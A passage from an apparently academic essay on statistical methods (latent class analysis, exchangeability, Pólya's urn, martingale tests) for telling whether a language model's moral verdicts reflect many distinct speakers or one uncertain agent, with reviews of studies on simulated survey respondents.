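Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need each respondent's answers to fit together, because real surveys ask the same person many questions. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item questionnaire about personal values, with all items in one context. With only ordinary instructions, the models' answers either barely varied between runs or were inconsistent on items about the same value. We would not expect either result from a crowd of speakers who each have settled values.

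The results changed when Rozen and colleagues told the models to answer as a person who cares about one value, such as protecting nature. The prompt mentioned only that value, yet scores for related values also rose and scores for opposing values fell, much as they do in people. The models, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, are now old. But the study shows that a model can learn which values go together and still not answer like a coherent respondent until the prompt describes one.

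More recent simulators let the model read its earlier answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, put related questions into one prompt so that, for example, a respondent's answer about the importance of religion could help to predict their view of same-sex marriage. Across four surveys and four models, this was generally more accurate than asking one question per prompt. But questions in the same prompt also shared a larger set of the respondent's real answers, so the links between simulated answers may not explain all of the improvement.

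Huang and colleagues compared the methods more directly. They trained one version of a model to answer survey questions separately and another to answer them in sequence, with its earlier answers as input. Their own method combines two networks. The first learns how often people choose each answer, and the second learns from complete questionnaires which answers occur together. The second network generates 16 candidate questionnaires for every simulated respondent. The program then selects among whole questionnaires so that the totals match the first network's predictions. Ideally, this corrects the totals without changing the odds ratios that link the answers.

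The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-9B on value questions that were not in its training data. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to related questions vary together. The other two columns give the distance between simulated and human answers, first for single questions and then for groups of related ones. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Error in Cronbach's alpha | Single questions | Groups of questions |
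|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Separate answers | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Answers in sequence | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Combined method | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

Answering in sequence made the respondents much more coherent but their totals less accurate. The combined method did well on both coherence and accuracy but still fell short of real data. Two random samples of real respondents differed by only 0.007 in alpha and by less than 0.001 on groups of questions.

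The network that generates these questionnaires receives only a short description of a respondent's background and the answers so far. It therefore relies on carry-over to make one respondent's answers fit together, and it learned from real questionnaires which answers people tend to combine. In such a simulator, carry-over produces distinct speakers, so finding carry-over in a chatbot would not by itself refute the many-speakers account. It would matter more whether a chatbot's moral verdicts influence each other in the patterns found among people, or mainly through the kind of general yes-or-no signal that Armstrong found.

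## What latent class analysis can recover

Two answers per sheet can always fit both accounts, but longer answer sheets allow a stricter test. If a model's verdicts come from a few kinds of speaker, its answer sheets should fall into a few kinds. Latent class analysis is the standard method for finding such groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. A latent class is an unobserved group whose members have the same answer probabilities on each item, here a dilemma. Paul Lazarsfeld set out the method in 1950, and Leo Goodman extended it in the 1970s.

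### The probability of a whole answer sheet

Suppose there are $r$ classes. Class $i$ produces a share $\pi_i$ of the sheets, and its members answer "permissible" to dilemma $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. If $x_j$ is 1 for "permissible" and 0 for "wrong", a sheet with answers $x_1, \dots, x_J$ has probability

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_J) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \pi_i \prod_{j=1}^{J} p_{ij}^{x_j}(1-p_{ij})^{1-x_j}.$$

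The product on the right assumes local independence, meaning that answers are statistically independent within each class. Answers can still be correlated across the whole set of sheets. A first "permissible" can make a second one more likely, but only because it is evidence of which class the sheet came from.

In its simplest form, the many-speakers account predicts several classes with answer probabilities near 0 or 1. An agent that makes a new draw for every answer would produce a single class, with a probability near 0.7 of answering "permissible" on each dilemma. The table compares a crowd of two firm classes with a single class that has the same totals. In the crowd, 70% of the speakers answer "permissible" with probability 0.95 on each of three dilemmas, and the other 30% do so with probability 0.05, so 68% of all answers to each dilemma are "permissible".

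| "Permissible" answers on the sheet | Two firm classes | One class at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| Two | 9.7% | 44.4% |
| One | 4.6% | 20.9% |
| None | 25.7% | 3.3% |

### Fitting the classes and choosing their number

Analysts usually look for the class sizes and answer probabilities that make the observed sheets most likely. In a common procedure, the analyst starts with a guess at these numbers and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that each sheet came from each class. In the two-class example, a sheet with two "permissible" answers and one "wrong" has a 97.8% chance of coming from the approving class. The analyst then re-estimates the sizes and probabilities from the sheets, weighting each sheet by these chances, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall,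 so analysts run it from many starting guesses.

The procedure needs to know the number of classes in advance. Analysts therefore fit several models and compare them. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, for example, fitted models with one to nine classes to fifty questionnaire items and compared them on several measures. One of these was the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

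where $k$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ is the number of sheets and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better, so an extra class has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its extra parameters.

With three dilemmas, a one-class model has three parameters and a two-class model has seven. For 100 sheets from the two firm classes, adding the second class would improve the fit term by about 140 on average and add a penalty of 18. An analyst could easily tell that these sheets did not come from a single class.

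### How many dilemmas are enough

Two dilemmas never determine the classes if there is more than one, even with unlimited data. Two classes already need five parameters, but the table of answer pairs has only three independent numbers, because its four frequencies add up to 1. For example, the half-copying agent, whose second answer copies the first half the time, gave "permissible" twice on 59.5% of sheets, once on 21% and never on 19.5%. Two different crowds would produce the same table. In one, a class of 70% answers "permissible" with probabilities of 1 and 0.85 on the two dilemmas, and a class of 30% with probabilities of 0 and 0.35. In the other, the classes make up 60% and 40%, and their probabilities are about 0.96 and 0.30 on both dilemmas.

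With a third dilemma, there are as many independent frequencies as parameters. Eight sheets are possible, which gives seven independent frequencies, and two classes have seven parameters: one for the class sizes and three answer probabilities for each class. But equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes a case that Goodman found, with three classes and four yes-or-no items. It has 14 parameters and 15 independent frequencies, but the distributions that the model can produce have only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data.

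A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives a condition that does guarantee uniqueness. For each of three items, write a table with one row per class and one column per possible answer, and fill it with the answer probabilities. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks satisfy

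$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2r + 2,$$

then the answer frequencies determine every class size and answer probability. (The labels remain arbitrary, so it makes no difference which class we call the first.)

For two classes, the ranks must add up to 6. A yes-or-no dilemma has two columns, so its rank is at most 2, and it reaches 2 when the classes answer yes with different probabilities. Three dilemmas are therefore enough if the classes differ on all three.

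To handle more classes, Allman and colleagues combine several items into one. Two yes-or-no dilemmas make a single item with four possible answers, which can have a higher rank. They prove that $r$ classes are generically identifiable from $p$ yes-or-no items if

$$p \geq 2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Five dilemmas are enough for three or four classes, and seven for up to eight. "Generically" means that exceptions exist but that parameters chosen at random would have no chance of hitting one. According to the short history in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates*, by Ouyang and Xu (2021), earlier work had found that latent class models for yes-or-no items are never identifiable in the strict sense, which allows no exceptions. The generic result explains why researchers had nonetheless used them successfully for decades.

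These theorems assume that a latent class model produced the data and that we know the number of classes. For a language model, part of what we want to find out is whether the first assumption holds and, if so, how many classes there are.

### Recovering the crowd from its answers

When the assumptions hold, the method works well. In the example of the two firm classes, suppose the analyst sees only the answer frequencies. Let $\pi$ be the size of the approving class and $d$ the gap between the two classes' answer probabilities, which here is the same for all three dilemmas.

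The analyst needs two quantities besides the average. One is the covariance of a pair of answers, the average product of their deviations from their means. The other is the third central moment, the average product of all three deviations. In a two-class model they are

$$c = \pi(1-\pi)d^2 \quad\text{and}\quad t = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)d^3.$$

In the example, every pair has a covariance of 0.1701, and the third central moment is −0.0612. Combining them so that $d$ cancels out gives

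$$\frac{t^2}{c^3} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)} = 0.762.$$

Only class sizes of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy this equation. The third moment is negative, so the approving class is the larger one. The covariance then gives $d = \sqrt{0.1701/0.21} = 0.9$. Since the overall frequency is 0.68, the approving class answers "permissible" with probability $0.68 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.95$, and the other class with probability $0.68 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.05$.

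The analyst has worked out from anonymous answers alone how many speakers of each kind there are and how sure they are. Any number of answers to a single dilemma would have provided far less information. The third dilemma is essential because the analyst needs the third moment to distinguish the size of the classes from the distance between them.

### Two classes with no crowd behind them

Suppose the half-copying agent also answers a third dilemma, again copying its first answer half the time. The second and third answers are each still "permissible" with probability 0.85 if the first was "permissible" and 0.35 if it was "wrong".

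A two-class model fits these sheets exactly.

| Class | Size | First dilemma | Second dilemma | Third dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Disapproving | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two-class model fits because the second and third answers are independent once we know the first, so local independence holds with the first answer as the class. The two classes differ on every dilemma, so Kruskal's condition also holds, and no other two-class model fits. With 100 sheets, adding the second class would improve the BIC's fit term by about 48 on average, again for a penalty of 18. The analyst would be right to reject a single class, but could then wrongly conclude that the answers came from a crowd of speakers.

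If every later answer copied the first in the same way, adding dilemmas would not expose the mistake, but changing their order might. The probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 occur for whichever dilemma comes first, so they would shift if the researcher put a different dilemma first. A firm speaker's view of assisted dying should stay the same wherever that dilemma appears.

Other kinds of carry-over are easier to detect. Suppose each answer copies the one just before it half the time. With three dilemmas, two classes still fit exactly, because the first and third answers are independent once we know the middle one. With four dilemmas they no longer do. In a two-class model, the covariance between items $j$ and $k$ is $\pi(1-\pi)d_j d_k$, where $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the gaps between the classes on those items. It follows that

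$$c_{12}\,c_{34} = c_{13}\,c_{24}.$$

Neighbouring answers from the agent that copies its previous answer have a correlation of 0.5, and answers two places apart have a correlation of 0.25. All the answers have the same variance, so the left side is four times the right.

An analyst can still make the model fit by adding classes. Four classes, one for each combination of the second and third answers, would fit the four-dilemma sheets exactly. Bowers and Culpepper (2023), in *Domain Latent Class Models*, explain why this always works. Local independence often fails when items overlap or follow each other in time, and extra classes account for the dependence by dividing respondents into smaller, more uniform groups. At the limit, there is one class for every possible sheet. Ten yes-or-no dilemmas allow 1,024 sheets, so 1,024 kinds of perfectly sure speaker could explain any results unless the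 many-speakers account limits the number of kinds.

Bowers and Culpepper instead propose a model that merges dependent items into one joint item, so that class membership no longer has to account for the association between those answers. For the half-copying agent, this would allow a single class in which all three dilemmas form one joint item with eight possible answers. That model and the two-class model each have seven free parameters and fit exactly, so their BIC scores are the same. A model of the copying itself would score better than either because it needs only two parameters, the 70% chance and the copying rate, but the researcher would have to think of testing it.

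### Differences of kind and differences of degree

A latent class model can also fit exactly when answer sheets differ only by degree. For example, each sheet might have its own level of leniency, which is its probability of "permissible" on each dilemma. Suppose these levels follow a beta distribution with parameters 3.5 and 1.5, a smooth curve with an average of 0.7, a single peak at about 0.83 and no separate groups. With three dilemmas, the frequencies of the sheets depend only on the averages of the leniency level, its square and its cube. A model with two classes can match all three averages, and therefore fit the frequencies exactly, if about 65% of the sheets belong to a class with a probability of 0.84 and 35% to a class with a probability of 0.45.

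Sheets with more dilemmas would reveal more of the curve. An exact fit needs three classes for five dilemmas, four for seven and five for nine. So if the best number of classes keeps rising as a researcher adds dilemmas and collects more sheets, the differences may be a matter of degree. With few sheets, the BIC would select a small number of classes and hide this increase.

Psychologists have known about the problem for decades. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, cite proofs that a model with n classes implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model with n − 1 continuous traits. One of their sources is Molenaar and von Eye's *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994). Means, variances and covariances alone therefore couldn't distinguish the five personality traits that many psychologists believe in from six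 types of person. Lubke and Neale warn that analysts who assume classes may find too many of them in a population that varies continuously, and that those who assume continuous traits may find too many traits in a population that consists of classes.

*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* gives an example of a false continuous trait. In the example, people answer meaningless survey questions in a few distinct styles, such as choosing from the same part of the scale throughout. A model with one continuous trait perfectly fitted simulated answers from four such groups, even though the groups had no natural order.

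The equivalence covers only averages and covariances. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) shows that the two kinds of model generally give different estimates when analysts fit them to the full distribution of the data. Latent class analysis of answer sheets uses the full distribution, but with only a few yes-or-no dilemmas, that distribution contains little information beyond the averages and covariances, as the leniency example shows.

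A researcher can test a set of classes against evidence other than the answers that produced them. Muthén's *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling* illustrates this with students whose slow progress in mathematics from grades 7 to 10 predicted that they would drop out of high school. For a language model, a researcher could check whether one class mostly comes with reasons about consequences and another with reasons about duties. If so, the classes would be more than a convenient summary of the verdicts, but it would still be unclear whether two speakers had given those reasons or one agent had reasoned in two ways.

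### What it means for John to have a 70% chance

The choice between many confident speakers and one uncertain agent has a parallel in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Suppose a model of test responses gives John a 70% chance of answering an item correctly. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, discusses two interpretations of this probability. On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, John's own answers vary by chance, and he would get the item right in 70% of repeated attempts. On the random-sampling interpretation, 70% of the population from which we randomly drew John would get it right.

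Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the second interpretation with numbers that match the running example. Of all the people at John's level of ability, 70% would answer the item correctly with probability 1, and 30% with probability 0. They write, "There is no random variation located within the person." Both interpretations use the same formula and fit the same data. Rasch, the Danish statistician who developed one of the most widely used test models, began from the stochastic subject. The first assumption of *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* is that each encounter between a person and an item has its own probability of a correct answer.

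Latent class analysis can find groups whose answers go together, but it can't show whether the variation left within a group is hesitation or disagreement. A single class with a probability of 0.7 on each dilemma could be one agent that makes a new draw each time or, as with uncorrelated answers to two dilemmas, many firm speakers with unrelated opinions. Finding a single class is therefore weaker support for the one-agent account than it first appears.

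Borsboom and colleagues use the term "local homogeneity" for the assumption that each person varies in the same way as the population. They argue that asking John again can't test this assumption, because the probability in the model refers to independent repetitions, and John would remember the earlier attempts. Psychometricians imagine washing John's brain between attempts to make them independent. For people, the assumption is therefore untestable, and it does not follow from the rest of the model.

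Language models reverse the difficulty. Each fresh sample starts with a clean memory, so no brainwashing is needed, but nothing guarantees that the same John answers each time. Assigning a persona in the prompt seems to help, and in experiments many personas give steady answers, but a persona such as "a retired teacher" still describes many different people. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, points out that the "person" in a psychometric model may itself be a subpopulation. If a persona prompt still allows several speakers, the spread of answers under it could again be disagreement between them.

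Borsboom also warns against treating differences between people as a mechanism inside each of them. The statement that John's intelligence is one standard deviation above average describes his position relative to other people, and would be meaningless without them. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied to the 2003 paper that a hidden variable can only be a cause if changing it would change at least some individuals' answers. Borsboom thinks this argument is incomplete, because John's relative position would also change if other people's intelligence changed. But he agrees that reading the models purely as descriptions of a population is unsatisfying and can't support much of what psychologists do with them.

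If a language model's answer sheets divided into strict and lenient classes, we would learn how the sheets differ, but not whether the network contains a strict speaker and a lenient one, or whether either produced a particular sheet. Borsboom and colleagues mention a case in which a statistical model fits data without explaining them. When a researcher records people's coin tosses as if they were answers to test items, the data fit Rasch's model perfectly, although the coins have no ability for it to measure.

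### What audits of simulated respondents have found

Two 2026 studies examined whether models that play survey respondents reproduce both the totals and the structure of human answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a 68-item questionnaire about work, divided into 12 subscales, that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and job, and had each model complete the questionnaire as each person.

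The simulated answers were too coherent: subscales that should measure different things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues, often overlapped. In the models' answers, an average of 67% of the pairs tested were too closely related to count as separate, compared with 33% in the employees' answers. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, matched the human figure. The models also used less of the scale. The average spread within one questionnaire was 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people. A simple classifier could tell every model's questionnaires from the human ones almost perfectly.

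How many models reproduced the underlying human structure depended on the questionnaire. For the items on work performance, all 30 models whose answers allowed the analysis matched the human grouping of items better than chance. For attitudes to change, only 16 of the 37 models did. On the work-engagement items, random reshuffling could easily have produced the similarity to the human structure found in ten models, even though some of their scores looked respectable.

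Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two explanations for the excess coherence. A model may reduce a detailed profile to a single idea, such as "hardworking", and answer everything accordingly, or it may pick a point on the scale early and keep returning to it. The first corresponds closely to a firm speaker and the second to carry-over, and the study could not separate them. The researchers split the questionnaire into 12 separate requests for five models, which changed the scores considerably, but they measured subscale coherence only when all the items were in one request.

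Excess coherence is a reason to be cautious about latent class analysis. If a model's answers are more strongly correlated than a person's would be, the answer sheets will fall into fewer and sharper classes, and the speakers will look more decided than they are. A researcher who compared a chatbot's classes with those of real people could mistake this for evidence of many unusually principled speakers.

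In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated respondents fall into the same groups as the people they imitate. They sampled 500 people for each of two tasks from a long-running panel of Dutch households. Three models predicted each person's later answers from four kinds of information, ranging from background facts alone to a summary of past answers with the most relevant ones attached. The researchers then clustered the people by their real answers and the simulated respondents by their predicted answers, and compared the two sets of clusters.

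The measure of agreement is 1 if the two sets of clusters are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. On the panel's core surveys, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and information scored 0.011 or lower. The highest score was 0.133, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a summary and some matching past answers. Yet the same simulations came much closer to the human totals than a model with no information about the respondents did. For GPT-5.4, the distance between simulated and human answer distributions fell from 0.530 without that information to 0.306 with it.

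A model can therefore get better at reproducing how many people give each answer without reproducing which people fall into the same group. So it is risky to infer from realistic totals that a model contains a realistic set of speakers. The simulated respondents may still have formed groups, but different ones. Both studies also told the model whom to play and asked mostly about work, attitudes and everyday life. Neither applied latent class analysis to moral verdicts from a model with no assigned persona, which is the case that matters here.

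### A control with known speakers

A researcher could test the method on a crowd whose members are known before using it on verdicts from an ordinary prompt. One persona might judge acts by their results, and another might follow strict rules. The researcher would first put each dilemma to each persona many times in separate contexts to measure how sure that persona is. They would then collect 700 answer sheets from the first persona and 300 from the second, remove the labels, and analyse the sheets exactly as if they had come from an ordinary prompt.

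The analysis should recover two classes of about 70% and 30%, with roughly the answer probabilities the researcher measured beforehand. It should also put most sheets in the right class. If the personas have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 on three dilemmas, an analyst who knows these figures would misplace fewer than 1% of the sheets. With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.35, the error rate would be about 13%, so each sheet should include more dilemmas when the speakers are less decided. The researcher should sample at a temperature of 1, because a lower temperature would make the speakers look more decided than they are.

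Statisticians have run similar tests on artificial data. *Latent class analysis was accurate but sensitive in data simulations* imposed known classes and added random variation. The method recovered the classes quite well, though classifying respondents became harder as the variation grew. In an earlier study that took its extra variation from real measurements, the method failed to reproduce the imposed classes. The later study suggests that this was because the method had picked up genuine groups in the real data. Similarly, if list order or wording affects a language model's answers, the analysis may return four classes when the researcher put in two.

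Two further controls would show how often the method wrongly finds several speakers. In the first, the researcher assembles artificial sheets by taking each answer from a different fresh sample. These answers are independent by construction, so the analysis should return a single class. In the second, the researcher describes one persona who is undecided about all the dilemmas and collects real sheets from it, with the model able to see its earlier answers as it continues. If these sheets also divide into an approving and a disapproving class, then finding two classes in the model's unprompted verdicts would not be evidence of two speakers.

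## What exchangeability shows and what it leaves open

Because a latent class may have a different answer probability for every dilemma, two classes were able to fit the answer sheets of a single agent that copied its first answer half the time. A researcher can remove this freedom by asking equivalent dilemmas, such as one case of assisted dying retold with new names and towns. A speaker with a fixed view then has the same chance of answering "permissible" each time, so two "permissible" answers and one "wrong" should be equally likely whether the "wrong" comes first, second or last.

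The copying agent fails this check because a single "wrong" is more likely to come last than first. It answers "permissible", "permissible", "wrong" with probability 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.089, but "wrong", "permissible", "permissible" with probability 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.037.

### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not change when we reorder its members. For yes-or-no answers, this means that the probability of a sheet depends only on how many answers of each kind it contains. In work that began in the late 1920s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves like repeated flips of one coin picked at random from a bag. If $k$ of the $n$ answers are "permissible",

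$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\pi(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the coin's bias, or its chance of landing on "permissible", and $\pi$ is the mixing distribution, the distribution of biases among the coins in the bag. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) gives the general form, which covers sequences of any kind of data. A latent class model in which each class has a single probability of "permissible" for all the dilemmas is a bag with only a few kinds of coin.

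The researcher has to list the answers in the order the model gave them. If the researcher instead shuffles equivalent dilemmas for every sheet and lists the answers by dilemma, the list will be exchangeable even if the model constantly copies its earlier answers, because the shuffling mixes up the positions.

### Why fresh samples pass for free

Fresh samples from one prompt are trivially exchangeable, because they are independent draws from the same distribution and reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep de Finetti* that exchangeable answers may be correlated, so they need not be independent. For fresh samples in the running example, the bag contains only coins with a bias of 0.7. A crowd of firm speakers gives the same result, because only something that stays fixed through the whole sequence can show up as a mixture.

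In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) assumes this independence for repeated calls about the same question and lists cases where it could fail, such as feedback between calls or a server that reuses hidden state. Liu then shows how much a researcher can learn from two calls per question. A model that is right 70% of the time overall might always be right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, or it might have a 70% chance of being right on each question. Both calls are right for 70% of questions in the first case and 49% in the second.

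This result is easy to misapply when a study includes many dilemmas. Suppose a model always answers "permissible" to 70% of them and always answers "wrong" to the others. Two fresh samples on the same dilemma will always agree, and if we pool the pairs across dilemmas, their correlation is 1, just as it is for firm speakers. But this correlation comes from differences between the dilemmas, so we can't use it to tell whether many speakers or one agent is answering.

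### Recovering the bag from long sheets

If a model answers many equivalent dilemmas in one context, a speaker's view can last from one answer to the next. As the sheet of answers gets longer, the share of "permissible" answers approaches the bias of that sheet's coin. A researcher could therefore plot a histogram of the shares from many long sheets, which would approximate the mixing distribution. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, note that a given exchangeable sequence has only one such distribution.

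The three bags in this table all give 70% "permissible" answers to any single dilemma.

| Coins in the bag | Two "permissible" answers in a row | Ten in a row | Share of "permissible" on long sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% with a bias of 1, 30% with a bias of 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% or 0% |
| Half with a bias of 0.9, half with 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.17 | About 90% or 50% |
| All with a bias of 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.03 | About 70% |

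With 100 answers per sheet, the three histograms would look quite different. Short sheets give much less information, which is why two classes could match a smooth range of leniency on three dilemmas.

Baker and colleagues used this method on a network they had trained on sequences from coins whose biases followed a distribution they had chosen. They had the network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens and recovered the distribution from the frequencies in those sequences alone. But this network had learned only from exchangeable sequences, whereas a chatbot has learned mostly from ordinary text, in which order matters a great deal.

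### Pólya's urn

If a researcher finds an exchangeable set of sheets and recovers a bag of coins with many different biases, it does not follow that each sheet came from a different speaker with a fixed tendency. An urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied shows why.

Put a weight of 0.7 for "permissible" and 0.3 for "wrong" into an urn. Draw an answer with a probability proportional to its weight, add one unit to the weight of that answer, and repeat. The chance of two "permissible" answers is

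$$0.7 \times \frac{1.7}{2} = 0.595.$$

"Permissible" then "wrong" has probability 0.7 × 0.3/2 = 0.105, and the reverse order has 0.3 × 0.7/2, which is the same. The order never matters, because each reordering multiplies the same numbers in a different sequence. For $k$ "permissible" answers out of $n$, the probability is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1.7 \times \cdots \times (k - 0.3)\;\times\; 0.3 \times 1.3 \times \cdots \times (n-k-0.7)}{n!},$$

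where either product is 1 if there are no answers of that kind.

Since the urn's answers are exchangeable and can continue forever, by de Finetti's theorem there is a bag of coins that gives the same probabilities as the urn for answer sheets of every length. The biases in this bag follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.7 and 0.3. About 43% of the coins have a bias above 0.9, about 8% have one below 0.1, and the rest lie between. The average squared bias is 0.595, which is the probability of two "permissible" answers from a coin drawn from the bag, and also from the urn.

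The bag describes a crowd of speakers, each with a fixed tendency and most far from neutral. In the urn, a single agent starts with a slight lean, and each time it gives an answer it becomes more likely to give that answer again. However many sheets of answers the researcher collects, they provide no evidence for one description over the other.

Changing the strength of the reinforcement makes the urn equivalent to a different crowd. If each draw adds $s$ units, any two answers have a correlation of $s/(1+s)$. When $s$ is very small, the answers are nearly independent and the equivalent coins all have biases close to 0.7. When $s$ is very large, the urn almost always repeats its first answer, and the coins have biases close to 0 or 1. So even a histogram with every sheet at 0% or 100%, the clearest sign of confident speakers, could come from one agent that answers at random once and then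 stays consistent.

The urn also matches the narrowing reading of the many-speakers account step by step. After $k$ "permissible" answers out of $n$, the urn's chance of giving another is $(0.7+k)/(1+n)$. Someone using Bayes' rule to infer which coin from the bag is in use gets the same figure. A network that infers who is speaking from its earlier answers and an agent that simply reinforces its own habits can therefore give each answer the same probability at every step. Ye and Namkoong emphasise that the hidden bias is entirely a function of the infinite sequence of answers, and de Finetti preferred to think in terms of predictions about observable things.

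### Answers that balance each other

The theorem can fail for short sequences. Suppose an agent that faces ten equivalent dilemmas decides to answer "permissible" to exactly seven of them, with every order equally likely. Its answers are exchangeable, and the chance that the first two are both "permissible" is 7/10 × 6/9 = 0.467. No bag of coins with an average bias of 0.7 can bring that chance below 0.49, because the average of the squared biases is at least the square of their average. Coins with fixed biases never produce a negative correlation, but any two of this agent's answers have a correlation of −0.11.

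Exchangeable answers can balance each other this way only if there are few of them. The variance of the number of "permissible" answers cannot be negative, so the correlation between any two of $n$ exchangeable answers cannot be below $-1/(n-1)$. The limit is −1 for two answers, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for a hundred. A long sheet with strong negative correlations between neighbouring answers therefore cannot be exchangeable.

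Language models tend to balance their answers when asked to be random. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 flip 20 imaginary coins. Eight real flips in a row switch between heads and tails 3.5 times on average, but most of the models' sequences switched about five times per eight flips, even at high temperatures. People also switch too often, though usually less than the models did.

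In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it picked A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for a list of draws in one call, the proportions were close to the target, but the draws were not independent. Neighbouring draws were negatively correlated for a fair coin and positively correlated for an uneven target.

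A moral question isn't a request for randomness, so we can't assume that models balance their verdicts. A model might still balance them if a long list of similar cases looks like a request for variety. Negative correlations on moral sheets would rule out both a crowd of speakers with fixed tendencies and a self-reinforcing urn. They would show that earlier answers influence later ones, but either a single agent or a crowd of speakers who each try to seem balanced could produce them.

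### The martingale test

A further check asks whether a model's predictions about its own answers stay consistent. A sequence has the martingale property if, given the answers so far, the chance of each answer is the same for the next dilemma as for any later one:

$$P(X_{n+1} = x \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(X_{n+m} = x \mid X_1, \dots, X_n).$$

The right-hand side averages over all the answers the model might give in between. The model generates those answers itself, without new information from outside, so on average they should not change its predictions.

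In every exchangeable sequence that can continue forever, the next answer and the one after it have the same chance of being "permissible", given the answers so far. After two "permissible" answers, Pólya's urn gives a third with probability 2.7/3 = 0.9. The probability that the fourth is "permissible" is also 0.9, since 0.9 × 3.7/4 + 0.1 × 2.7/4 = 0.9. An agent that copies its previous answer half the time lacks this property. After a "permissible" answer, its chance of another is 0.85 for the next dilemma but 0.775 for the one after.

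If a model fails the test, no bag of coins can describe its answers, but passing doesn't show that one can. For example, an urn that adds one unit after the first draw and five after the second passes, even though a lone "wrong" among its first three answers is over three times as likely to come first as last. A bag of coins would make those two positions equally likely.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to language models. In one experiment, they gave models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a list of 50 results like coin flips and had them continue it. Most models passed when they added 25 results, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they added 100. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not learning from the list as Bayes' rule requires. The models they tested are now several generations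 old.

Later research softens this conclusion. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and measure how much this worsens the models' predictions. After 256 coin-like results, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were worse than exact Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits per result, and Qwen2.5-14B's by 0.011 bits. (A fair coin flip carries one bit of information.) A bag of coins can therefore approximate a model's predictions well even if it isn't exactly right. But the researchers supplied the coin-like results, and a model might treat a list of its own verdicts differently.

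Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, came closer to moral verdicts by having models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This is consistent with an exchangeable sequence after a short warm-up, but as Kim and colleagues point out, a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. For example, the agent that copies its previous answer says "permissible" 70% of the time at every position and still fails the full test.

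Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest another problem, which is that asking a model to keep answering can itself change its answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered repeatedly, its overall distribution favoured the correct option on 50% of the common-sense questions, compared with 78% when they asked each question directly. Starting the list with five independent answers from the model brought the figure back to 78%. The drop makes it harder to treat the settled distribution as the model's underlying belief, as they do. Moral dilemmas have no answer key that would expose such a change, so a researcher should at least compare the share of "permissible" answers on long sheets with the share in fresh samples.

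### Reversing the order of two questions

Exchangeability is the wrong requirement when the dilemmas differ, because a firm speaker may approve of one act and condemn another. A researcher can instead ask the same two questions in both orders. If speakers have fixed views that don't depend on the order, the share who approve of the son's act and condemn the nurse's will be the same whichever question comes first.

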